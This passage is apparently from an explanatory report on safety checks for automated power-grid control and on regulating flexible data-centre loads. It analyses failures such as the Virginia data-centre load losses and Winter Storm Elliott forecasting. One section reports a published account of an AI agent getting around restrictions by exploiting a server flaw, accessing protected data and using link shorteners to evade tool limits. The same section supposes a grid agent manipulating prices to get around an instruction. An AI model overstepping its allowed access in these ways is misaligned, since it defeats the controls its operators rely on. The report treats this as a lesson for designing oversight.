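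*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested shields on simulated grids. After a forced line outage on a 14-bus grid, a learned controller lasted an average of about 50 of 200 time steps without a shield and 158 with one. The shield overrode the controller about 24 times per run, and the most heavily loaded line still peaked at an average of 114% of its rating. A controller that combined a shield with a higher-level learned policy lasted all 200 steps and kept the peak to 85%. On a larger grid, the unshielded controller lasted all 200 steps, and adding a shield changed the peak loading by only a few percentage points.

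This is weak evidence that shields work. The outage test covered 20 runs, and the paper says in one place that the shield replaces a vetoed action with the nearest permitted one and in another that it replaces it with no action. The 114% figure is still a useful warning, because an outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and vetoing bad actions doesn't remove that overload.

### When an agent and its check share a mistake

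These guarantees apply to the grid in the model. Rafy's proof assumes that every command passes through the check, that the equipment obeys only released commands, and that the model predicts the grid's response exactly. Access controls can enforce the two assumptions about commands, but no model predicts a real grid exactly. In Rafy's simulations, TwinGridShield approved a substantial share of unsafe actions when the actual line ratings were lower than those in its model.

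The problem is worse when the agent and the check use the same data. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 times, and the check misses one harmful action in 1,000. The chance that a harmful action gets through is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{agent fails}) \times P(\text{check fails} \mid \text{agent fails})$$

If the agent and the check fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if the agent goes wrong because the records show an open switch as closed, a check that uses the same records will probably go wrong too, and the combined chance could be close to one in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Xia points out that the agent and the check then agree because they share data, so their agreement confirms nothing.

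Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), showed how hard independence is to achieve. They had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

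Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

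Several of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders as seen from a chosen point. Versions from one university also shared failures with versions from the other. Some advocates of writing several versions criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

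The same pattern appears in programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was using the wrong circle to test whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

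These figures don't apply directly to a power-flow check, because it does a different job from the agent it supervises. But they support Sha's doubts about relying on diversity alone. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or different sensors, because copies of a program share its design faults. A second language model reading the same state estimate as the first would add little diversity in algorithms or sensors.

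On local grids, the shared mistake is often in the utility's records. Geth reports that Australian networks have no single reliable source for this data, that building a network model from mapping records can be very hard, and that very few schemes for setting limits model the low-voltage lines explicitly. One common error is to record a customer on the wrong one of the three phases. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) found that such errors damaged its network model more than wrong line impedances did, because they assign measurements to the wrong equations. Geth still favours limits based on physics, since a utility can explain them, audit them and defend them in court.

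### Margins, independent measurements and trial steps

The simplest protection against a wrong model is a margin. With a 5% margin on the three-bus grid, the check holds line 1–3 to 171 MW, and the agent may restore 3 MW from generator 2 instead of 30 MW. A 10% margin would have covered the error in the rating, but it would also have blocked every restoration and required the 12 MW cut even if the rating had been right.

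Xia measured how often a margin makes the check refuse safe requests. The test used a simulated neighbourhood circuit where software asks to release curtailed solar power, which can push voltage too high. A margin of 0.5% made the check refuse about half of the safe requests, and a margin of 1% made it refuse all of them. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so a utility would see fewer refusals in ordinary operation.

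Independent measurements can make a large margin less necessary. Xia's check reads the voltage at four smart meters where the model predicts the largest rise, and requires at each of them that

$$V_{\text{meter}} + \Delta V_{\text{predicted}} \le V_{\max}$$

The starting voltage then comes from a meter outside the data that the agent used, and only the predicted rise depends on the model.

The software can test the predicted rise by carrying out a quarter or half of the action and comparing the change at the meters with the prediction. A meter that always reads slightly high doesn't affect this comparison, because the same error appears before and after. On the three-bus grid, the software would restore 15 of the 30 MW, which should raise the flow on line 1–3 from 170 to 175 MW. If the flow rises to 180 MW instead, generator 1 may be supplying the power, and the software can stop before the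 other 15 MW raises the flow to 190 MW.

In Xia's simulations, meters and trial steps together removed more than two-thirds of the wrong approvals caused by wrong phase records. The 0.5% margin removed about as many, but the meters and trial steps blocked only about a fifth of safe requests when the records were correct. Some wrong approvals remained because the smart meters carried the same wrong phase labels, which made them less independent than they seemed. Others remained because a quarter-size step often produced a discrepancy too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Very occasionally, the trial step itself broke the voltage limit.

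To catch the wrong rating on line 1–3, the utility needs evidence about the line itself, such as an inspection or a sensor that measures the conductor's temperature or sag. A flow meter or a trial step would not reveal the error, because the flow would rise exactly as the model predicted while the line overheated.

Checks can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. A check of flows and voltages alone would let software cut power to a warehouse that is holding a hospital's vaccines, or curtail the same street every evening. Geth notes that limits based on physics tend to curtail customers near a substation less than those far away, and that utilities struggle to justify their decisions when they try to make the limits fairer. A utility could add a list of protected sites and a monthly cap on each customer's hours of curtailment, but its staff would have to choose the cap and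 keep the list up to date.

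## The case for judging automated loads by performance

Flexible data centre operators, aggregators and some utilities think whoever operates the load should be responsible for the software and any checks on it. Regulators would specify the response the grid needs, meter what the load delivers and penalise failure. If a data centre has promised to cut its demand by 50 MW within ten minutes, the same rule would apply whether an employee, a timer or a neural network made the cut.

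Relays, batteries and thermostats already act without approval, and grid operators pay batteries to correct frequency based on tests and meter readings. Vendors also revise software far more often than regulators revise rules, so a rule about one kind of software would soon be out of date. Errors in the utility's network records can distort a power-flow check but not a meter reading.

*Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) argues for judging data centres by performance. Sivaram runs Emerald AI, which sells software for curtailing data centres' power use. In September 2026 the company founded the AI Energy Management Alliance with Google and the chip maker NVIDIA. The alliance calls itself "technology-neutral" and wants regulators to reward any data centre that measurably relieves the grid, whether it slows its computing, discharges a battery or runs its own generators. The main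 reward it seeks is an earlier grid connection. Sivaram writes that a new American data centre can wait a decade or more to connect. In June, FERC, the federal energy regulator, told six regional grid operators to accommodate large customers that accept limits on their power draw in return for faster connections.

New York's regulator wants to know about the software as well as the results. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September the state's Public Service Commission gave utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. One risk the commission named was "functional brittleness", meaning software that works until conditions change. Metering a load's performance detects this problem only after the software has failed.

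### From enrolment to payment

A customer enrols by stating how much load it can cut and how quickly. It installs a meter and a communication link, and usually has to pass a test. *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers* (Walsh, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) advises American states to define a flexible large load by four enforceable numbers: the size of the cut, how quickly it happens, how long it lasts and how many hours a year it is available. The paper recommends that the commitment be voluntary but long-term, and in place before service begins, so planners can build less grid for that customer.

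The operator then sends instructions. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes a London trial in which each signal gave the notice period, the power target, the duration and the time allowed for ramping down and back up. None of these fields specified how the customer should make the cut.

To measure the response, the operator subtracts metered consumption $M$ from the baseline $B$. If the operator requested a reduction $R$ and the customer delivered $D = B - M$, a simple contract might pay, for each hour,

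$$\pi \min(D, R) - \lambda \max(0, R - D)$$

where $\pi$ is the price per megawatt-hour delivered and $\lambda$ the penalty per megawatt-hour missed. Suppose the cold-storage warehouses have a baseline of 30 MW, receive an instruction to cut 20 MW, and still draw 13 MW. They have delivered 17 MW. At a price of $100 and a penalty of $300, they earn $1,700 and lose $900, leaving $800 for the hour. A customer can inflate the baseline by using more power beforehand, so some contracts cap the draw itself, for example at 10 MW until 19:00.

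The penalty has to exceed what the customer gains by ignoring the instruction. The London cluster drew about 1.35 kW for each graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI computing, so one megawatt-hour ran about 740 GPUs for an hour. If each GPU earned $3 an hour, together they would earn their owner about $2,200 from that energy, and the owner would lose less by paying a $300 penalty than by giving the energy up.

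*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that utilities and data centres were still looking for common operating guidelines. EPRI released Flex MOSAIC, a technology-neutral scheme for classifying data-centre flexibility, in March.

### Trials of software that curtails data centres

Emerald AI ran its first field trial in May 2025, on 256 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that two local utilities asked for a 25% cut in power use lasting three hours at times of peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The software delivered the cut on both days they asked for it, and met its targets in all 33 of the trial's experiments, which covered 212 computing jobs.

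Every job stayed within its service terms, but those terms allowed substantial slowdowns. The team sorted jobs into four tiers, which could lose none, 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed. In the four job mixes it tested, 44% to 63% of the machines ran work in the most flexible tier. A data centre that mostly handles real-time user queries would have much less work that could be slowed down.

The software used a trained simulator to predict how each job's power and speed would respond to a lower power cap, a pause or fewer GPUs. The simulator's error was about 4.5% of average power. Algorithms designed by engineers then chose which jobs to slow. Emerald AI measured the results itself, using the GPUs' power readings, which leave out cooling and other equipment. If each chip draws its usual maximum of 400 watts, a 25% cut is about 26 kW, which is less than four home car chargers draw.

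Emerald AI and its partners published two further trials in 2026. One, in London, ran for five days in December 2025 on 96 newer GPUs that together drew 130 kW. National Grid, the network company, and EPRI sent 22 dispatch events containing more than 200 separate targets, some without warning. (National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* counts the targets as 200 events.) The cluster met every target. It cut its draw by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. In a third, it held a 10% cut for more than ten hours while the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance. The partners used test jobs that they had picked to resemble commercial work.

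The London evidence is better than the Phoenix evidence because people outside Emerald AI chose when to send the signals and how large a cut to request, though Emerald AI still collected the measurements. As a check, Nebius, which runs the data centre, supplied readings from meters on the equipment racks. These readings came at most every 20 seconds, so a 40-second response spans only about two of them. Emerald AI also used them to train the model that estimated the cluster's total power. During the trial, a second model learned how each type of job responded to power caps and pauses. The cluster's ordinary scheduling software set the order of priority among jobs.

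In the other trial, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) moved work between two 60 kW Oracle clusters, one in Virginia and one in Chicago. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* reports that they capped the power of the Virginia GPUs for three hours, and a load balancer sent about 10% of the requests to Chicago, where responses were now faster. The requests came from a program that generates test traffic, but real users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. The load balancer routed requests by measured response times, and the paper mentions no learned model. Emerald AI's team again took the power readings, and Oracle supplied rack data to check them.

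The table sets the two trials of local curtailment against the example thresholds that Walsh and colleagues suggest.

| | Walsh and colleagues | Phoenix | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 50% or more of contracted capacity | 25% of average draw | Up to 40% |
| Speed | 5 to 10 minutes | 15 minutes, as the utilities asked | About a minute for 40% |
| Duration | 4 hours | 3 hours | 2 to 10 hours |
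| Availability | 2% or more of the year, about 175 hours | 33 experiments | 22 events in five days |

Software alone has not yet cut load as deeply as suggested in these trials, so a data centre would probably also need batteries or generators to qualify. Smaller cuts could still be valuable. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that 25% cuts for up to 200 hours a year would let the American grid take on as much as 100,000 MW of new data centres.

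Scale is the larger uncertainty. Emerald AI, NVIDIA and their partners plan to open Aurora, a flexible data centre of nearly 100 MW in Virginia, by the end of 2026. It would be about 770 times the size of the London cluster, and its software would have to coordinate cooling and several electrical systems as well as GPUs. The American Public Power Association reports that the city utility in Santa Clara, California, is starting a pilot in which it will use Emerald AI's software to dispatch data centres that also run Emerald AI's software. An independent meter is more important there because one company's product would both send the instruction and carry it out.

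### Google's agreements and Texas's breakers

Google has gone furthest in turning flexibility into contracts. In August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce or reschedule machine-learning work when their grids are short of power. Sivaram puts Google's national demand-response portfolio at roughly 1,000 MW, but does not report how much load Google has cut during demand-response events or which decisions it leaves to learned software.

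Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, makes the ability to curtail a condition of connecting to the high-voltage network for customers that connect after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Utilities must have a protocol, and any equipment it needs, for cutting off these customers when operators shed load. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, may also order large customers with substantial backup generation to switch to that generation or reduce their demand once it has used nearly all the services it can buy in the market.

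A separate part of the law creates a service that pays loads of at least 75 MW to curtail during emergencies. ERCOT must give these customers at least 24 hours' notice of an expected emergency, and they must stay curtailed until it ends or until they can safely return. Customers that already cut consumption when prices rise can't take part, presumably because they would be paid for reductions they would make anyway.

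In an early test of the law, the state's utility commission ruled in July 2026 on a 260 MW data centre beside a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the data centre must be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes in an emergency, by opening a breaker if necessary, and can't join paid demand-response programmes tied to the arrangement. The developer had argued that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate.

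The law has no provisions about learned software, and they are hardly necessary where the utility has a breaker. If the data centre's program fails to reduce the load, the utility can still disconnect the site. That protects the grid better than a fine, though it ends every computing job that has no backup power. It also works only for large, separately connected sites, because no utility has a breaker for each of 200,000 car chargers.

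### When every device complies

Suppose 200,000 home chargers of 7 kW each wait for a cheap tariff that begins at midnight. Every charger does what its owner wants and what the tariff encourages, and together they add

$$200{,}000 \times 7 \text{ kW} = 1{,}400 \text{ MW}$$

almost at once. On a 100,000 MW system with generators that store four seconds' worth of energy, frequency would start to fall by about 0.1 hertz per second, faster than after the loss of a 1,000 MW power plant. The jump is about as large as the 1,380 MW that two British power plants lost within seconds on 9 August 2019, in an event that ended with automatic relays cutting off about 1.1 million customers.

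If each charger instead waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, about 333 of them start each second, and load rises by

$$\frac{1{,}400 \text{ MW}}{600 \text{ s}} \approx 2.3 \text{ MW per second}$$

or 140 MW a minute. Automatic generation control can follow a rise like that if enough plants and batteries are available.

Britain requires such a delay in its Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021. Most new home and workplace chargers must by default wait for a random period of up to ten minutes before a scheduled start or another automatic change in charging. They must also allow the maximum to be raised remotely to 30 minutes. Owners can override the delay, and a charger can skip it when providing a grid service that needs a fast response. The rule prescribes a function inside the charger, which a strict performance-based approach would leave to the manufacturer.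 But a regulator can't rely on penalising individual chargers after a surge, because each one adds only 7 kW.

Thermostats cause a similar surge when a demand-response event ends. Suppose 100,000 air conditioners draw 3 kW each when running, and on a hot afternoon half of them are running at any moment, drawing 150 MW in total. The utility raises the temperature settings for two hours, and the houses warm up. When the settings return to normal, nearly all the air conditioners run together and draw close to 300 MW until the houses cool. A ten-minute random delay makes this rebound start more gradually, but the houses may need an hour or more to cool, so most of the excess remains. The utility can avoid this excess by restoring the normal settings to groups of houses in turn over the evening.

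Data centres can rebound too, since postponed jobs still have to run. To limit this, the Phoenix utilities required the cluster in their test to restore its load gradually and stay below its earlier level. Moving work elsewhere creates a different problem. When Williams and colleagues curtailed the Virginia cluster, the Chicago cluster drew an extra 3.1 kW, a trivial amount. But if many large data centres moved their work from Virginia to Illinois on the same afternoon, each would meet its own target while together they strained the Illinois grid.

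Supporters of performance rules can reply that all of this can go into the rules. A regulator could measure an aggregator's whole fleet and require that

$$\left|\sum_i \frac{dP_i}{dt}\right| \le R_{\text{fleet}}$$

where $P_i$ is the draw of device $i$ and $R_{\text{fleet}}$ the fastest change allowed for the group. The aggregator could meet the limit with random delays, staggered schedules or a learned controller. This is a good answer for a single fleet. If ten aggregators each have a limit of 140 MW a minute and all respond to the same price, however, their combined load can rise by 1,400 MW a minute. The operator would have to divide one limit among them, at 14 MW a minute each, and hold back some room for customers who respond to prices without an aggregator.

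A ramp limit also doesn't control how much power the loads eventually draw or where they draw it. Ten chargers on one street will draw 70 kW within ten minutes even with random delays, and that may be too much for the local transformer. Preventing this overload requires a local cap, such as the hourly limits PG&E sends to some customers.

The harder problem is that meter records don't show how a fleet will behave in conditions it has not yet met. A fleet may follow its instructions on 200 summer evenings and still behave differently in a winter freeze, when phone networks are failing and every house is cold. Unlike a relay, a learned controller has no settings from which an engineer could predict that behaviour. Contracts have a similar gap because they measure responses to instructions, and data centres have dropped off the grid together during a voltage dip without being instructed to.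 NERC is now developing standards for computational loads.

Penalties are least effective at preventing the most damaging failures. An aggregator worth $20 million can't pay for a blackout that costs $1 billion, so the threat of a fine gives it too little reason to guard against one.

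## What documented failures show about the source of the danger

Fines do least to prevent the worst failures, so a regulator needs some idea of their causes. Some advocates of strict oversight think machine learning itself is the hazard, because a learned controller has no written rules to inspect and may behave unpredictably in new conditions. If they are right, learned software needs its own rules, such as the security agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions.

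Others think learned software fails mostly for the same reasons as other software. Someone gives it wrong data, chooses a bad setting or grants it more authority than the job requires. If so, a rule that covers only neural networks would miss a simple timer with the same fault. The "technology-neutral" contracts that data-centre companies want are based on this view, as are power-flow checks, which test a command the same way regardless of what proposed it.

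Past failures can help settle the disagreement. If a failure would still have happened with an engineer's rule in place of any learned software, and with the same data, settings and authority, then learning didn't cause it. This test can mislead, since people may check a learned system's inputs less carefully than a formula's, but in most cases it separates failures that learning caused from those it didn't.

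### Virginia's data centres, 2024 to 2026

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and then tries to reconnect it. The equipment at each end of this line tried three times. Because the fault was permanent, these attempts caused more short circuits, for a total of six in 82 seconds. The line's protection worked correctly and cleared each one within 0.07 seconds. During each fault, voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

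About 1,500 MW of data-centre load then disappeared from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) found that the data centres' own protection had moved them to backup power, and that utility equipment had disconnected none of them. Some 1,260 MW left at the third dip in voltage and stayed away for hours. NERC traced most of the loss to a counter inside the data centres. With typical settings, the counter moves a site to backup power when

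$$N_{\text{dips in the last 60 s}} \ge 3$$

and the site stays there until a person reconnects it.

NERC's timings show that the two automatic systems conflicted by a narrow margin. The dips began 0, 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2 and 81.7 seconds after the first fault, so the counter reached three in under 16 seconds. The last three dips spanned 60.4 seconds, so they would not have triggered it alone. If the utility had left more than a minute between rounds of attempts, no 60-second period would have contained three dips.

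The counter followed a simple rule, and the incident involved no learned software. A study that tested the line's reconnection sequence against the data centres' settings would have caught the problem, but the grid's operators didn't expect the load to disconnect. NERC recommended that, before connecting a large load, utilities require a model of how it responds to faults.

A similar event removed about 1,500 MW in the same area on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free on another 230-kilovolt line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and from Dominion, the local utility, which blamed improperly tightened bolts. The line opened at 7:56:09 in the morning. Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33 and another of 1,099 MW at 7:57:40. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, a little less than the sum of Dominion's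 two figures.

PJM's area control error swung from −246 MW to +3,928 MW within about a minute, and frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM cut generation and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability but called the event the largest of its kind on its system.

Dominion's log shows attempts to reconnect the line about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after it first opened, almost exactly the same timing as in 2024. The log records the first loss of load just after the 21-second attempt. That is consistent with a counter set to three dips, although Dominion has not named a counter as the cause. Eighteen months after NERC described the problem, the same sequence apparently removed two and a half times as much load as in 2024.

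PJM attributes the second loss to the first. Voltage rises when load disconnects, and the high voltage drove more data centres to backup power. The second loss also came ten seconds after the line's last attempt to reconnect, which may have contributed. Capacitor banks, which raise voltage, then tripped off, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. If PJM is right, each megawatt lost in the first wave caused the loss of about 0.37 MW in the second. That ratio could be higher in a denser cluster of data centres. If it reached one, successive waves would not shrink, and the losses would continue until something lowered the voltage or no sensitive load remained.

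Engineers disagree about what to fix. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that no single setting was wrong in 2024, but nobody had coordinated them. The 2024 timings support Savalia's view, because most of the lost load had stayed connected through two deep voltage dips. Tolerating lower voltage would not have kept a site connected if its counter still registered each dip.

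Savalia also blames companies for copying one electrical design from campus to campus, which makes thousands of devices respond the same way. Learned software could have the same weakness. If an aggregator installs one trained model in 200,000 chargers, an input that causes one charger to malfunction will probably do the same to the rest. Hand-written firmware has this problem too, but its failures are more predictable.

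### A wind forecast a thousand times too large

On 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, a small Nordic power trader, meant to buy electricity in Finland for the following day. Instead it offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in every hour at −€500 per megawatt-hour, which meant it would pay buyers to take the power. The offer equalled about half of Finland's expected generation. The country's wind farms together produced just under 6,000 MW at their peak that winter.

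Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) reported that Kinect first blamed an internal system error. Three months later, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset, Kinect told the regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by 1,000. A substitute trader who didn't know about the error submitted the bid. An industry representative wondered whether somebody had confused kilowatts with megawatts. The published version of Kinect's explanation leaves out exactly how the error arose because that is treated as a trade secret.

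The exchange's software accepted the offer and calculated prices from it, which set Finland's price at −€500 for ten hours. According to a note from Finland's government, *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (Council of the European Union, 2023), the exchanges refused to correct the offer, and real power stations faced having to pay to produce. If they had shut down and Kinect had not honoured its offer, the country would have been far short of electricity for half a day.

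Nobody lost their electricity supply. Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) says the grid operator hoped producers would stay in the market, and they did. Kinect bought back nearly all the power it had sold and reportedly lost about €50 million.

Consumers made the problem slightly harder to manage. MTV Uutiset reports that the negative prices helped push Finnish consumption that Friday to its highest level of the year. A car charger that followed the price would have added load to the grid when part of the planned supply did not exist, and an operator judging the charger by its response to price would have concluded that it worked perfectly.

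Nothing in Kinect's public explanation suggests that a machine-learning model generated the bid. Even if a neural network had made the original wind forecast, multiplying it by 1,000 was a separate mistake that would have ruined a spreadsheet forecast too. Human approval did not prevent the error, because the person who sent the bid lacked the information to question it.

A very crude check would have worked:

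$$\text{offered output} \le \text{capacity the seller can call on}$$

Either Kinect or the exchange, Nord Pool, could have run this check. According to the Finnish note, the offer was about 100 times the normal size, so even a generous cap of ten times normal would have stopped it. But Nord Pool had no duty to apply one. Writing for Norway's regulator in *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland*, Galloway (2024) found that Nord Pool had violated none of its obligations under European market rules, but asked it to keep strengthening its own measures against such incidents.

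Grid operators make mistakes of this kind too. In 2022 Litgrid, which runs Lithuania's transmission network, placed an erroneous sell order, according to *REMIT fine in Lithuania* (Aviv, 2026). *NERC Imposes €21,500 Fine on Litgrid* (VERT, 2026) explains that the resulting trade left the Lithuanian system short of electricity and raised the price of balancing power. "NERC" here refers to VERT, the Lithuanian energy regulator. Neither account gives the size of the order or attributes the error to a learned program.

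### The storm that PJM's forecasts missed

Winter Storm Elliott reached the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. PJM forecast a load of 126,968 MW for 23 December and, as a precaution, called more than 155,750 MW of capacity into operation, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023). S&P Global reported that actual load was about 8% above the forecast. At 5:45 that morning, PJM had also forecast 119,745 MW for eight o'clock the next day. Sotkiewicz, in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, puts that forecast 8.62% too low, an error of roughly 11,000 MW, or the output of about eleven large power plants.

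The weather was outside the experience of PJM's forecasters and their models. Temperatures fell 29 degrees Fahrenheit in 12 hours, the largest such drop in operating records that began in 2014 (Fitzpatrick, 2023). The next largest was 22 degrees. Load was also far above that of the previous ten holiday seasons (PJM, 2023). The Southwest Power Pool, a neighbouring grid operator, told S&P Global that it lacked adequate historical data on extreme wind chill.

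A model that is accurate on ordinary days can fail on a very cold morning. Suppose it is trained on data from mild winters, when each one-degree drop in temperature adds 800 MW of demand. Below 15 °F, however, many heat pumps switch on backup electric heaters, and each further degree adds 1,500 MW. At 5 °F the forecast will be 7,000 MW too low, even if it was perfect at every temperature down to 15 °F.

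Winter Storm Elliott is the grid case that best supports the view that learning is the hazard, but the weakness was fitting to history, which learned software shares with much older methods. Grid operators fit their forecasting models to past load and weather. It is unclear whether PJM's model was machine learning in the modern sense, but a conventional formula fitted to the same winters would probably have failed too, and an experienced forecaster might have as well.

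Average accuracy conceals the problem. A forecaster with an error of 1.17% on 364 days and 8.62% on one has an average error of

$$\frac{364 \times 1.17\% + 8.62\%}{365} \approx 1.19\%$$

The worst day hardly changes the average error. Silverstein, an expert interviewed by S&P Global, called such averages "wholly inappropriate" for this reason and said operators should look at the size of the misses. PJM's error for hourly peaks was 1.17% in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*, a page of news summaries. In the next big winter storm, in late January 2026, PJM again made relatively large errors, this time forecasting too much load.

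A program could have compared the expected temperature drop, 29 degrees, with the largest in its records, 22 degrees, and warned the operator not to trust the forecast. PJM had planned for uncertainty with a margin of about 29,000 MW on 23 December, nearly three times the forecasting error. That margin would have covered the error if the plants had run, but many gas-fired plants performed badly. PJM still avoided ordering blackouts, although the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, to its south, ordered rotating outages.

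Demand response fell short by a much larger percentage than the load forecast did. Utility Dive reports that companies offering demand response told PJM they could cut 4,336 MW on 23 December and 7,400 MW on 24 December. They delivered about 1,100 MW (a quarter) on the first day and 2,400 MW (a third) on the second. An agent that relied on the companies' figure for the second day would have counted on 5,000 MW that was not available, however well it chose which customers to curtail.

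The holiday may explain part of the gap, since a factory that has already closed has little left to cut. Software can check for this by comparing each promise with live meter readings:

$$R_{\text{available}} \le M_{\text{now}} - M_{\text{min}}$$

where $M_{\text{now}}$ is the site's current draw and $M_{\text{min}}$ is the power it must keep using. A factory enrolled for 10 MW that draws 3 MW on Christmas Eve, and needs 1 MW for heating, can offer only 2 MW.

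PJM later changed its short-term forecasting to capture trends in extreme weather, according to its announcement of winter preparations. Its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) also called for a review of how PJM measures demand response, to see whether the results reflect the benefit to the grid.

### Thermostats that customers could not override

On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado lost control of their thermostats for several hours, the television station Denver7 reported. They had joined a programme that gave them bill credits for letting the utility adjust their air conditioning when demand was high. Customers could normally override an adjustment, but that afternoon their thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency and they could not change the temperature. Xcel said this was the first time in the programme's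 six years that customers had been unable to override an adjustment.

As far as the public accounts show, the software carried out an emergency instruction as the utility intended. Nothing suggests that a learned controller chose which houses to include, although one could have. Customers had authorised Xcel to lock the devices, but many evidently did not realise they had done so.

It is debatable whether this was a failure. If customers override too many devices in an emergency, the utility may have to cut power to whole neighbourhoods, which leaves people with no air conditioning. Locking thermostats for a few hours can do less harm. It is much harder to defend in a house where someone is ill from the heat, which the thermostat can't detect.

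A maximum indoor temperature, with an exemption customers could claim during the event, would have protected most of the people at risk and kept most of the load reduction. Requiring an operator's approval would have made no difference if the operator wanted the lock, and if any approval was missing, it was the customer's.

### An AI agent that worked around restrictions

None of the grid cases involves software that chose its own way around an obstacle, but a case from outside the grid does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude, its language model, while working as an agent on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get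 around limits on its page-fetching tool.

In most of the cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the cases. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on software that monitors for bad behaviour.

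Replacing the learned software with a conventional script would have changed the outcome here. Such a script usually returns an error and stops at a locked page, unless a programmer wrote a way around the lock. Claude found ways around it that nobody had written. Among these cases, this is the clearest evidence that learning can itself create a hazard.

Loosely limited authority still mattered, because Claude could act only through connections that people had given it. Anthropic immediately switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. This reduced what the model could reach without requiring retraining.

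The lesson for grids is that an agent may get around a restriction that exists only as an instruction. If a utility tells an agent not to curtail a certain warehouse, the agent might instead raise the price signal that the warehouse's own software follows. A separate check on the agent's commands therefore has to cover every way the agent can affect the equipment, including prices.

The lesson does not apply to every learned program. A controller that reads a tank's temperature and outputs "heat" or "wait" can make bad choices, but it has no other tools, so it can't look for a way around a restriction. Anthropic's examples also can't show how often an agent would evade a restriction in a control room, because the company published selected cases without a rate applicable to other work, and Claude was not operating electrical equipment.

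### The cases sorted by cause

The table puts each case under the cause that best explains it. Several had more than one.

| Main cause | Case | Scale | What the software did | Learned? | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated settings | Virginia, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Counted voltage dips and moved data centres to backup power | No | Study of the counters against the line's reconnection sequence |
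| Uncoordinated settings | Virginia, July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Moved data centres to backup power in two waves | No sign of it | The same study, plus a test at high voltage |
| Wrong data | Finland, November 2023 | 5,787 MW offered, no customers cut off | Set prices from an impossible bid | No sign of it | Cap on bid size |
| Wrong data | PJM demand response, December 2022 | Up to 5,000 MW short | Role of software unclear | Unknown | Comparison with live meters |
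| Conditions outside the data | PJM load forecast, December 2022 | About 11,000 MW too low for 24 December | Forecast demand | Fitted to past data; type unclear | Warning about unfamiliar weather |
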